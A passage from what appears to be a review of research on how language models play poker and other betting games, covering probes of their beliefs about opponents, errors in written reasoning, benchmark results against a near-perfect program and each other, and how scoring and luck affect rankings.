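A model may therefore have better information about its opponent than its answers suggest, and a test of stated beliefs could underrate it. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on about 1,300 hands labelled with the right answers and could learn how these particular agents bet. The models had to answer without such training. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether a linear formula could do as well as the probe using only the facts of the game. For two of the three quantities they tested, the formula did no better than chance, so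 the model itself must have done some of the computation. But they ran this check only on matrix games, in which two players choose A or B at the same time and a table gives their payoffs.

They also measured how beliefs changed during a hand. By Bayes' rule, when the opponent bets, an agent should multiply the odds that the opponent holds one card rather than another by the ratio of the probabilities that the opponent would make that bet with each card. The researchers measured these probabilities by giving the opponent's model each possible card and recording how likely it was to repeat its action. The correct update therefore reflected how the opponent actually played and did not assume equilibrium play.

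At first, the beliefs in the activations changed roughly correctly. By the third turn in poker, the correlation between the actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the updates also became too small. This weakness could be expensive in hold'em because the last bets often reveal the most, as in the earlier example of an opponent who bets three times.

### Changing the belief to see whether the action follows

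To test whether these beliefs affect play, Sobotka and colleagues added numbers to the model's activations to push it towards believing that its opponent held a higher card. They then checked whether its actions moved closer to those it chose when the opponent really did hold one. Random changes would have succeeded half the time. Similar steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, but steering gpt-oss 20B in poker did no better than chance.

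One explanation is that the model encodes a rough estimate of the opponent's hand but makes little use of it. Another is that the model's decision depends on a richer representation, only part of which the probe detects. Sobotka and colleagues leave both possibilities open but argue that either way the model fails to use accurate information that is easily available to it.

The evidence on payoffs doesn't depend on steering. In the matrix games, the researchers calculated that choosing the best action for the belief in a model's activations would have improved its expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play, although the only arithmetic required was a single comparison between two actions. Part of the problem was a bias toward the letter A, which persisted when the researchers listed B first. Mistral's bias toward one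 action in Leduc looks similar.

The researchers also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' actions a great deal but didn't reliably improve their results in either poker or the matrix games. A better estimate of the opponent's cards is therefore not enough if the model can't work out how to use it.

### Mistakes in written reasoning

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can also look there for the cause of a mistake. Dai and colleagues read this reasoning from games of Leduc and limit hold'em and found three recurring faults.

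The models made three kinds of error. They relied on rules of thumb where a professional would estimate ranges and odds. They also got facts wrong. GPT-4o called a king and ten of different suits weak and preferred to fold, although that hand wins about 60% of the time against a random one. Finally, they acted against their own stated conclusions, an error called the "knowing-doing gap". Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and three, and then raised.

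To measure how common these faults were, Dai and colleagues sampled 20 explanations from each of five models and had GPT-4.1-mini score them from 0 to 2, with 2 meaning no fault. These are the scores for limit hold'em:

| Model | Reasons beyond rules of thumb | Gets the facts right | Acts as it reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
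| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

The larger models made far fewer factual errors than the smallest. In every model, actions that contradicted the reasoning were the mildest of the three faults, so the gap between knowing and doing explains less of the bad play than one might expect. Each model was scored on only 20 explanations, so small differences are not meaningful. The gap between 1.85 and 1.88, for example, is less than one point on one explanation. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, also scored its own explanations, though Dai and colleagues report that its scores agreed closely with people's.

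These models acted much more consistently than the ones Kingston and colleagues tested, but the two tests measured different things. A model that reasons and acts in one reply has its reasoning in its context when it chooses an action. It may also write reasoning to suit an action it already favoured, so the two would agree even though the reasoning didn't affect the choice. A judge who reads an explanation can only decide whether the action seems to follow from it, while Kingston and colleagues calculated which actions did.

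*GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that a simple program can mark, so it needs no judge. In it, 17 models played eight games, including two-player no-limit hold'em with three raise sizes. Before acting in hold'em, a model had to look up its hole cards in a table of winning chances and report the figure. After the flop, it also had to name its best five-card hand.

GPT-4o got 95% of the first kind of question right and 75% of the second. Llama 3.1 405B got 92% and 44%. Llama 3.1 70B sometimes mistook two pair for a full house, bet heavily and lost all its chips. Newer models still misread cards in full matches. Models also made mistakes about the rules or their consequences. For example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet folded when they could have checked for free.

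Lin and colleagues conclude that correct intermediate answers predict results well. Their published scores support this for the eight games together, where the correlation across models is 0.92, but for hold'em alone it is only 0.32. Llama 3.1 405B had the third-best answers but lost chips, while Gemini Pro, which got about 10% of its answers right, had the third-best result. Luck probably explains some of this, since each pair of models played only 20 matches. Another likely reason is that both questions are about the player's own cards, so neither tests a belief about the opponent.

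Automatic marking can also make poor formatting look like poor reasoning. When Lin and colleagues later tested newer reasoning models on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 played well but scored only 0.18 out of 1 on the intermediate questions, often because it didn't give its answers in the required format.

### From toy poker to no-limit hold'em

The unchanging actions are the finding least likely to apply to frontier models. Even in small models, a slight rise in temperature removed most of them, and a different prompt changed which model showed them in Kuhn poker. Kingston and colleagues did not test any models that reason before answering, and they limit their conclusions to models of the size they tested. A larger study with models of about 30 billion parameters is under way.

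Sobotka and colleagues repeated their tests of stated beliefs on three stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned in writing before answering, and in almost every test their beliefs were much more accurate than those of the models that answered immediately. They also mostly lacked the preference for particular letters. Their updates still became less accurate as a matrix game went on, though more slowly than in the other models. Of all the weaknesses found in these studies, this decline seems the most likely to matter in hold'em, where a hand can contain many more bets than a hand of Kuhn poker.

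It is less clear whether stronger models act on what they believe. In matrix games with two actions, following its own stated belief would have earned GPT-5.4 mini more in only 8.5% of cases. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%. No-limit hold'em allows many bet sizes, and the value of each depends on later betting, so good results in a two-action game are weak evidence of good decisions in hold'em. However, GPT-5.4 mini did not reason in writing, and the researchers did not run this payoff test on the two models that did.

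Beliefs about an opponent's cards are also much harder to form in hold'em than in Kuhn or Leduc poker. A player in Kuhn poker has to weigh two possible cards, and a player in Leduc has to weigh three ranks. On the river in hold'em, each opponent could hold any of 990 hands. No model could usefully list 990 probabilities at every decision, so researchers would have to ask about groups of hands, such as flushes or missed draws, and the results would depend partly on how they chose the groups.

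The correct belief is also harder to define. A solver can supply a good approximation for two players, but with three or more there may be several equilibria, each implying a different belief. The method Sobotka and colleagues used for their three-player game avoids this problem by querying the real opponents on how they would have played each possible hand. In hold'em, working out the correct belief on the river would take 3,960 queries for a single opponent who acted once in each of the four rounds (990 possible hands × 4 actions). The method also requires the probability of each action, which researchers can read from an open model but might have to estimate from repeated answers for a closed one.

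## Two-player matches

Unlike a test of single decisions, a match requires a player to deal with the results of its earlier bets and with an opponent who responds to each new one. Researchers have used two kinds of two-player match. In one, every model plays the same near-perfect program, whose strategy never changes, so the score measures how many chips a model loses through its mistakes. In the other, the models play one another, so a model can also win chips by exploiting its opponents' mistakes.

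### Against a near-perfect program

Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI and published the results in March 2026. Both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. At each decision, the model received a description of the current hand, including its cards, the pot, the bets so far and the legal actions. It replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no odds calculator, no solved examples and no record of earlier hands. The lack of a record matters little here because GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and so has few patterns to exploit.

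These are selected results in bb/100, with luck partly removed by AIVAT:

| Player | Win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 | ±6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 | ±7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −18.2 | ±7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | ±8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | ±10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | ±7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | ±4.5 |
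| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | ±9.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | ±12.4 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 | ±13.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | ±15.1 |
| GPT-4o | −60.9 | ±15.0 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | ±3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | ±17.8 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | ±25.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 | ±29.9 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 | ±29.6 |

The margins are 1.96 times the standard deviations in the paper's detailed results. The paper's summary table gives margins of one standard deviation for the GPT-5 models and 95% margins for the others. It also gives GPT-4o a slightly different score, −64.9.

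OpenAI's best result improved from −136 to −16 bb/100 in two years and nine months. Reasoning before acting probably accounts for much of the gain, since GPT-5.4 lost 58 bb/100 without it and 18 with it. Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning setting from high to extra-high multiplied its cost by 3.6 but changed its result by only 2 bb/100, which is well within the margin of error. The top five results are too close to rank.

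Without the correction for luck, two models would have appeared to beat a superhuman program. GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning had a raw profit of 29 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 21 bb/100. Playing more hands to reduce the effect of luck would have been slow and expensive, because GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands already took 636 hours and cost $1,915.

According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, none of the major language models tested has beaten the program. Li and colleagues tested more models against it, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A later section covers those experiments.

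### What it costs to fold every hand

A player who always folds loses half a big blind per hand as the small blind and at most one per hand as the big blind. Over 100 hands, with 50 in each seat, that comes to at most 25 + 50 = 75 big blinds.

The real loss is smaller because the opponent sometimes folds first. If the opponent folds a share f of its small blinds, the folding player wins half a big blind in those hands instead of losing a whole one. The loss per 100 hands is then

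25 + 50(1 − f) − 25f = 75(1 − f).

The measured loss of 64.6 gives f ≈ 14%. GTO Wizard AI therefore folded about one in seven of its hands in the small blind, or slightly fewer if the folding program won some pots in which both players only checked.

In the table, Grok 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 without reasoning are indistinguishable from this floor. They may not have folded often, since they could have won many pots and lost the chips back in others, but overall their decisions were worth no more than folding. GPT-4 and the two smallest GPT-5.4 models did worse and would have lost fewer chips by folding every hand.

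### Misread cards and predictable play

Some of the lost chips come from misread cards. GPT-5.3, for example, got suits wrong in about 2% of hands. In one hand, it held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, and called a raise with what it described as "Q9s". Poker players use that notation for a queen and nine of the same suit, but the harness also writes the nine of spades as "9s". In all five examples of this error that Provost and colleagues publish, the second card is a spade. The double meaning of "s" may therefore cause much of the problem, and writing out the suits in words could test this.

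Other mistakes have no such explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to a pair of kings in its reasoning, but the shared cards contained only one king. GPT-4 counted five fives among shared cards that contained three, and predicted that the players would split the pot.

Misread suits can explain only a small part of GPT-5.3's loss. At two misread hands per 100, each would have to cost 8 big blinds to account for all of it, far more than such a mistake is likely to cost on average. Provost and colleagues also found weaknesses in strategy. In the small blind, GPT-5.3 raised and folded in the wrong proportions. In the big blind, facing a raise, it re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold all but the strongest hands against the re-raise, and bluff more often after a call because GPT-5.3 would have re-raised with its best cards.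 Provost and colleagues think that the models try to find the best action for the cards they hold, without considering the other hands they could have in the same situation.

Poker mistakes can be divided into two types. An expected-value (EV) mistake is an action that the equilibrium strategy never uses and that loses value even against a perfect opponent, such as folding a flush to a small bet. A frequency mistake is an action that belongs to the equilibrium strategy but that the player takes too often or too rarely. Always choosing rock in rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake, and it loses nothing on average until the opponent notices.

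GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so GPT-5.3 lost 16 bb/100 through its EV mistakes alone. An opponent that also exploited GPT-5.3's habits would win more, but the test cannot measure how much more.

### Models against one another

Game Arena lets the players notice each other's habits. Kelly lists adapting to an opponent's style among the skills its poker test requires. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose ten models that were leading as of February 2026 and had every pair play 20,000 hands, for a total of 900,000. Both players start each hand with 100 big blinds, half as many as in the GTO Wizard test, so the most a player can lose in a hand is also halved.

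A model can review only the current 100-hand episode, which is enough to reveal an opponent's frequent habits but not rare ones. On average, Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind to a raise 44% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so 8% of the time. After ten raises, an opponent would expect about four folds from Gemini 3 Pro and perhaps one from GPT-5.2. But spotting a player who bluffs too often on the river can take about 32 pot-sized bets, and an episode may contain only a few.

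Models also see both players' hole cards after every hand, including when a bluff succeeds, so studying an opponent is easier than at a real table. This information makes the prompt longer, even for a model that ignores it.

A model that closely follows the prompt's instruction to play GTO by default will adapt less than it could. The instruction may also change its basic play, since GPT-4 raised more hands when Gupta asked for GTO play. The final score therefore reflects both how a model plays when it attempts GTO and how readily it deviates from it. The harness doesn't list the legal actions. After two illegal replies in a row, it checks on the model's behalf if checking is legal and otherwise folds, so a model can also lose chips by misunderstanding the rules.

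The table gives the results in bb/100, followed by three habits before the flop, as percentages of the model's opportunities:

| Model | Win rate | 95% interval | Raises first from the small blind | Re-raises from the big blind | Folds the big blind to a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +47 | 40 to 54 | 92 | 35 | 8 |
| o3 | +30 | 22 to 38 | 87 | 34 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | +27 | 15 to 39 | 95 | 57 | 13 |
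| Claude Opus 4.5 | +18 | 12 to 24 | 88 | 12 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +13 | 6 to 20 | 89 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +6 | 0 to 12 | 72 | 16 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10 | −18 to −2 | 79 | 29 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15 | −19 to −11 | 53 | 6 | 44 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19 | −27 to −10 | 84 | 31 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | −95 | −103 to −87 | 98 | 18 | 21 |

GPT-5 mini lost more than the 75 bb/100 it would have lost by folding every hand. Its losses made up 68% of all chips lost in the tournament and raised the other nine scores by an average of 10.5 bb/100. A model's positive win rate in this table may therefore come only from its winnings against GPT-5 mini.

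GPT-5.2 beat all nine other models, winning between 57% and 76% of its episodes against each. Grok 4 won 90% of its episodes against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4's high total came from large wins in favourable matches.

Habits before the flop do not explain the ranking. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both raised more than nine hands in ten from the small blind, but their results differ by 141 bb/100, so most of that difference must come from what they did afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro played very cautiously, raising least and folding most, and lost chips overall.

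### Ratings of newer models

Plomecka and colleagues published ratings for 28 models in November 2026, based on 29,932 poker episodes, or almost three million hands. The ratings count episode wins, not chips, and the lowest-rated model gets 0. The last column gives the average cost of one decision in US cents:

| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 439 | 418 to 458 | 21.7 |
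| GPT-5.6 Sol | 417 | 403 to 433 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 412 | 396 to 431 | 15.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 379 | 367 to 392 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 377 | 362 to 391 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 375 | 362 to 389 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 366 | 355 to 378 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 364 | 352 to 376 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 363 | 351 to 375 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 358 | 345 to 371 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 353 | 342 to 366 | 2.3 |
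| Claude Opus 4.6 | 352 | 340 to 364 | 10.7 |
| o3 | 333 | 320 to 345 | 3.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 331 | 319 to 344 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 328 | 315 to 340 | 3.1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 324 | 311 to 338 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 315 | 303 to 328 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 313 | 301 to 326 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 312 | 300 to 326 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 311 | 299 to 323 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 299 | 283 to 314 | 9.8 |
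| Gemini 3 Flash | 297 | 282 to 312 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 290 | 276 to 304 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 264 | 246 to 280 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 215 | 189 to 240 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 209 | 184 to 233 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 187 | 157 to 213 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | −76 to 66 | 3.0 |

The poker data end on October 8, so newer models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are missing.

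GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points, so it should win about 53% of their episodes, though the two models' intervals overlap. It leads GPT-5.2, the winner of the earlier tournament, by 76 points and should win about 61% of episodes against it. If one hand's result has a standard deviation of 13 big blinds, a model needs an edge of roughly 35 big blinds per 100 hands to win 61% of episodes.

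Spending more doesn't reliably lead to a higher rating. Gemini 3.7 Flash matches Claude Fable 5.1's rating at about a nineteenth of the cost. At about 258 decisions per episode, one episode costs roughly $56 for GPT-6 Astra and $3.60 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Plomecka and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had nearly equal ratings across all ten games in an earlier release. Sol won their poker match by 118 episodes to 82, a margin that luck would rarely produce. In a sample of 2,000 hands, Opus bet or raised in 50% of its actions and Sol in 29%. Sol also used about twice as many reasoning tokens per decision, whereas in most of the board games Opus reasoned more and won easily.

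### Games that no guide has covered

Remembered advice could help a model in hold'em, especially before the flop. If the ten models in the first tournament had all recalled the same charts, they would have raised about equally often from the small blind. Their frequencies instead ranged from 53% to 98%, so they either remembered the advice poorly or did not rely on it.

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) removed the advice altogether by testing models on newly generated two-player betting games. Their program chooses the deck, the number of private cards, the order of betting and extra features such as auctions, then writes a rulebook. They generated 12,351 games and rejected most, for example because one seat won too often under random play. From the remaining 2,000, they picked 50 that differed from one another as much as possible.

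One of these games uses eight cards: the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player antes 3 chips and gets three private cards, and players have several chances to peek at the opponent's hand. At the showdown, players add up their card ranks, with 3 extra points for a pair of jacks and 3 points off for every king. A model can still use general ideas such as bluffing, but it can't have memorised how strong a hand is in this game.

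Twelve models played 40,412 single-deal matches, repeating every deal with the seats swapped. They had no information about their opponent's identity and no memory of earlier deals. GPT-6 Astra came first, though its lead was too small to be certain. Llama 3.3 70B was far behind in last place.

The leading models played well without published advice. In the 27 games small enough to solve, five frontier models broke even against an equilibrium player, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (95% interval −0.24 to +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal. A game's resemblance to Kuhn or Leduc poker did not predict how closely its results followed the overall ranking. The ranking was similar in ten further generated games without betting, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

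Frontier models can therefore play some unfamiliar betting games very well by reasoning from the rules. Shadarevian and colleagues did not test hold'em, so their results don't show how much remembered advice helps the models in that game.

It is also puzzling, since models from the same companies still lose at least 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. The size of the game probably explains much of the difference. Shadarevian and colleagues could not solve their hardest games, so the break-even result comes mostly from easier ones. They also measured how much the best action in each game depends on what happens later in the deal. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips per game in the third of games with the least dependence and 5.0 in the third with the most. Hold'em has four rounds of betting, and a player often makes or loses most of the money in the last two.

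### Using an opponent's weakness

To exploit an opponent, a player has to discover a habit and then find the best reply to it. Shadarevian and colleagues tested the second step separately. They had three language models write complete strategy programs for 20 of the games, and other models then played against these programs. The rules described the program's strategy in some matches but not in others. Knowing the strategy improved a model's result by 0.72 chips per game, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

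In five solved games, they could also compare each model with the best possible reply, on a scale where 0 is the worst response and 1 the best:

| Model | Strategy described | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores above 1 come from sampling error. The two stronger models took nearly all the available chips when they were told how their opponent would play. But each match was a single deal, so the models had almost no opportunity to work out a hidden strategy.

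Game Arena's episodes do provide that opportunity, but there is no clear evidence yet that the models use it. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compare models' results over whole episodes, not how those results change between the first hands and the last. GPT-5.2 might have won by studying its opponents or by making fewer mistakes from the start. Rerunning the same matches without the record of earlier hands would help to separate the two explanations. Comparing early hands with late ones would not require new matches, because Game Arena has published every hand. But that comparison can miss a player who adapts within the first few hands, as Kingston and colleagues found with a program designed to learn.

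A fixed opponent with an obvious weakness should make adaptation easier to measure. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses three such opponents in two-player hold'em. One calls every bet, one folds too many middling hands, and one opens with many hands and bets often on the flop but becomes much more cautious later. The stacks reset after each hand, and the cards come from a fixed sequence, so every agent gets the same deals. Agents can carry lessons forward in a memory or a revised prompt. Against the opponent that calls every bet, an agent should stop bluffing and bet more with its good hands. An agent that discovers this should win more as the match goes on, while near-equilibrium play would miss much of the extra profit.

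### Why the rankings disagree

The table brings together models that appear in at least two of these tests. The first two columns of results are in bb/100, the third is a rating, and the last is in chips per game:

| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | Game Arena, chips | Game Arena, episode wins | GENSTRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 439 | +0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 379 | +0.45 |
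| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 353 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20 | – | 352 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −108 | – | 328 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | −18 | – | 312 | +0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | 290 | +0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −31 | – | 187 | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22 | +18 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30 | −15 | – | – |
| Grok 4 | −60 | +27 | – | – |

Grok 4 was 42 bb/100 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Game Arena but 30 bb/100 behind it when each played GTO Wizard AI. Both differences are too large to attribute to luck.

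Grok 4's frequent re-raises are a likely explanation. Suppose Dev raises to 2.5 big blinds and Fay, in the big blind with a worthless hand, re-raises to 8. She adds 7 to the pot to win the 3.5 already there. If she always loses when Dev continues, she needs him to fold two thirds of the time to break even. Compared with folding, she gains 0.9 big blinds on average against an opponent who folds 75% of the time and loses 1.75 against one who folds half the time. Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time, often with its worst hands. This can earn chips from models that respond badly, but a near-equilibrium program won't fold often enough to make it profitable. Gemini 3 Pro plays more cautiously, which avoids some large losses against a strong opponent but wins little from weak ones.

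Gemini 3.1 Pro's low rating may have more to do with the scoring, because a count of wins doesn't reflect the size of each loss. In the first Game Arena tournament, GPT-5 mini lost six times as many chips overall as Gemini 3 Pro but won 65% of the episodes between them. If Gemini 3.1 Pro plays as cautiously as its predecessor, counting wins would lower its rating in the same way. Its results are much better in the two tests scored by chips.

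Shadarevian and colleagues saw a similar effect within a single set of matches. When they counted wins instead of chips, the order of the twelve models changed noticeably, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. But the five models that appear in both Game Arena tables rank in the same order by chips and by episode wins.

A model's results can also depend heavily on its settings. GPT-5.4 mini did far worse than GPT-5.4 against GTO Wizard AI, where it played without reasoning, but slightly better than GPT-5.4 in Game Arena. It almost certainly reasoned there, since it used about 16,000 tokens per move in chess. The harness can make a large difference too. Plomecka and colleagues retested eight models after updating their harness, and all eight models' overall ratings across the ten games rose, by between 21 and 101 points. The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6, was nearly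 as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

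## Tables of three to ten players

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each of ten models play 180,000 hands of two-player poker. Researchers who seat different models together at larger tables have dealt far fewer hands, between 1,000 and 20,000 in total. Their results are therefore better evidence of how language models play than of which one plays best.

PokerBattle was a five-day online event in late October 2025. Van der Hoeven, in *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, summarises an analysis of its hands by the poker player Victoria Livschitz. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied how willingly models take risks at six-player tables. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, seated three copies of Claude Sonnet together and let some of them keep notes. The table compares these studies with three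 that earlier sections introduced:

| Test | Models | Seats | Hands | What a model sees of earlier hands | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 17 | 10 | 20,000 | The current 100-hand game | Finishing order |
| Poker Arena (Singla and colleagues) | 7 | 7 | 1,000 | A notebook it writes itself | Chips and nine skill scores |
| *Interactive Benchmarks* | 6 | 6 | 5,000 | A short list of recent actions | Chips |
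| PokerBattle | 9 | 9 | 3,799 | Statistics and its own notes | Dollars |
| Rong and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 3,000 per main setting | Nothing | Share of hands entered and raised |
| Lin and Hou | 1 | 3 | 2,000 | Its own notes, in half the sessions | Depth of its notes on opponents |

Two related designs fall outside this comparison. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mixes language models with other kinds of program, a design covered in a later section. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues), models write poker programs that then play one another at six-player tables.

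### Profits that luck can explain

Every model in PokerBattle started with $100,000 in play money. The blinds were $10 and $20, and a full stack was $2,000, or 100 big blinds. OpenAI's o3 won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won $33,641 and Grok won $28,796, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. The gap between first and second was

(36,691 − 33,641)/20 = 152.5 big blinds.

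o3's lead over Claude comes to 4.0 bb/100 over the 3,799 hands reported in tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. If one hand's result has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, the standard error is about 16 bb/100 for each model's win rate and about 23 bb/100 for the difference between two models. The lead is less than a fifth of the latter, so it is no evidence that o3 plays better than Claude. A single hand could have changed the order. In one hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro committed 500 big blinds with a pair of queens against o3's pair of aces.

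The top three won $99,128 between them, almost exactly the $100,000 that Llama 4 lost. Llama entered more than 60% of hands, and Livschitz found that other models detected this and tried to play more pots against it. The final order may therefore depend largely on which models were in the pots when Llama lost its chips. o3's profit of 48 bb/100 is about three standard errors above zero, so o3 probably played better than this field's average, but Llama lowered that average considerably.

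The test in *Interactive Benchmarks* dealt 500 hands to the same six models at each of ten tables. Its big blind was 100 chips, so a profit in chips per hand is also a profit in bb/100. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 31.8 ± 42.4. The second number is the standard deviation across the ten tables, which describes how far one table's result typically lies from the average. The average itself is more certain, with a standard error of

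42.4/√10 ≈ 13.4 bb/100.

With only ten tables, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors in each direction. These are the three models with published profits:

| Model | Average (bb/100) | Spread across tables | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +31.8 | 42.4 | 13.4 | +1 to +62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +27.9 | 53.5 | 16.9 | −10 to +66 |
| GPT-5 mini | +22.2 | 71.3 | 22.5 | −29 to +73 |

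Gemini 3 Flash probably made a real profit, but the results don't separate it from the other two. Luck alone would produce most of the spread. A standard deviation of 42.4 bb/100 over 500 hands corresponds to a per-hand standard deviation of 9.5 big blinds, close to the 8.8 in Pluribus's six-player match.

GPT-5 mini's result is still surprising because it lost 95 bb/100 in Game Arena's two-player matches, far below the bottom of its interval here. The opponents were different, and a six-player table lets a cautious player avoid difficult decisions. GPT-5 mini folded 71% of its hands, which would lose heavily in a two-player game. A model's rank in two-player matches may therefore not predict its rank at a larger table well.

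Singla and colleagues describe their main experiment as "50 sessions of 1,000 hands", which sounds like 50,000 hands. Each session had only 20, so the total was 1,000. The results confirm this, because the hands that the seven models won add up to exactly 1,000:

| Model | Hands won | Sessions won | Total chips | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 194 | 14 | +15,730 | ±9,900 |
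| Grok 4 | 190 | 8 | +3,705 | ±6,300 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 146 | 5 | −937 | ±5,400 |
| GPT-5.4 | 180 | 9 | −1,060 | ±7,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97 | 4 | −2,095 | ±5,200 |
| Qwen3-max | 130 | 7 | −2,785 | ±5,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 63 | 3 | −12,558 | ±5,800 |

The margins come from the published spread between sessions. Only Claude's profit and Kimi's loss are clearly different from zero. Claude's lead over Grok is about two standard errors, so even its first place is not quite certain.

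The sample is less informative than 1,000 ordinary hands because of how the sessions are structured. Everyone starts with 1,000 chips, and the blinds rise every five hands, from 5 and 10 to 50 and 100 in the last five. A few late all-ins can therefore outweigh all the hands before them.

### When survival counts

Ten models start each game of the Vals AI test with 200 chips, or 100 big blinds. Vals AI introduces the test by asking which model can make the most money, but it uses TrueSkill to rate the models by finishing order, which is slightly different. Every model that goes broke ranks below every survivor.

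This scoring rewards survival as well as profit. Suppose that early in a game a player can go all-in with a 60% chance of doubling a stack of 200 chips. The bet gains 40 chips on average, so a player who wanted only chips should take it. Now suppose that players who double up early usually finish second, those who keep their 200 chips finish fifth, and those who go broke finish last. The average finishing place after the all-in is

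0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2,

slightly worse than fifth. A player who cares about finishing place should decline the bet unless the chance of winning is above 62.5%. Maugin and Cazenave describe a similar shift in tournaments, where players put more weight on survival and on reaching the prize money as the tournament goes on.

Folding every hand would also do better here than in a test that counts chips. At a ten-player table, a player who always folds loses 1.5 big blinds every ten hands, or 15 over the game, and would finish with about 170 chips. The losses rise somewhat after eliminations, because the blinds come round faster. That player would still finish above every model that went broke, so a cautious model could earn a respectable rating without playing well.

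GPT-5.2 ranked first in December 2025 with a rating of 1,132, and Gemini 3 Flash came third at about a tenth of the cost. DeepSeek V3.2 was rated 1,090, 42 points below GPT-5.2. If Vals AI kept TrueSkill's default allowance for luck, GPT-5.2 would finish ahead of DeepSeek in about 57% of games. GPT-5.1 placed seven positions below its predecessor, GPT-5. Noise in the ratings could easily produce that gap between closely related models, although GPT-5.1 may actually play worse.

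### Skill scores and chips

Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips in Poker Arena but ranked only fifth of seven on the average of the nine skill scores. Grok 4 had the highest average, 0.614 on a scale from 0 to 1, against Claude's 0.575. Singla and colleagues take this as support for scoring the skills separately.

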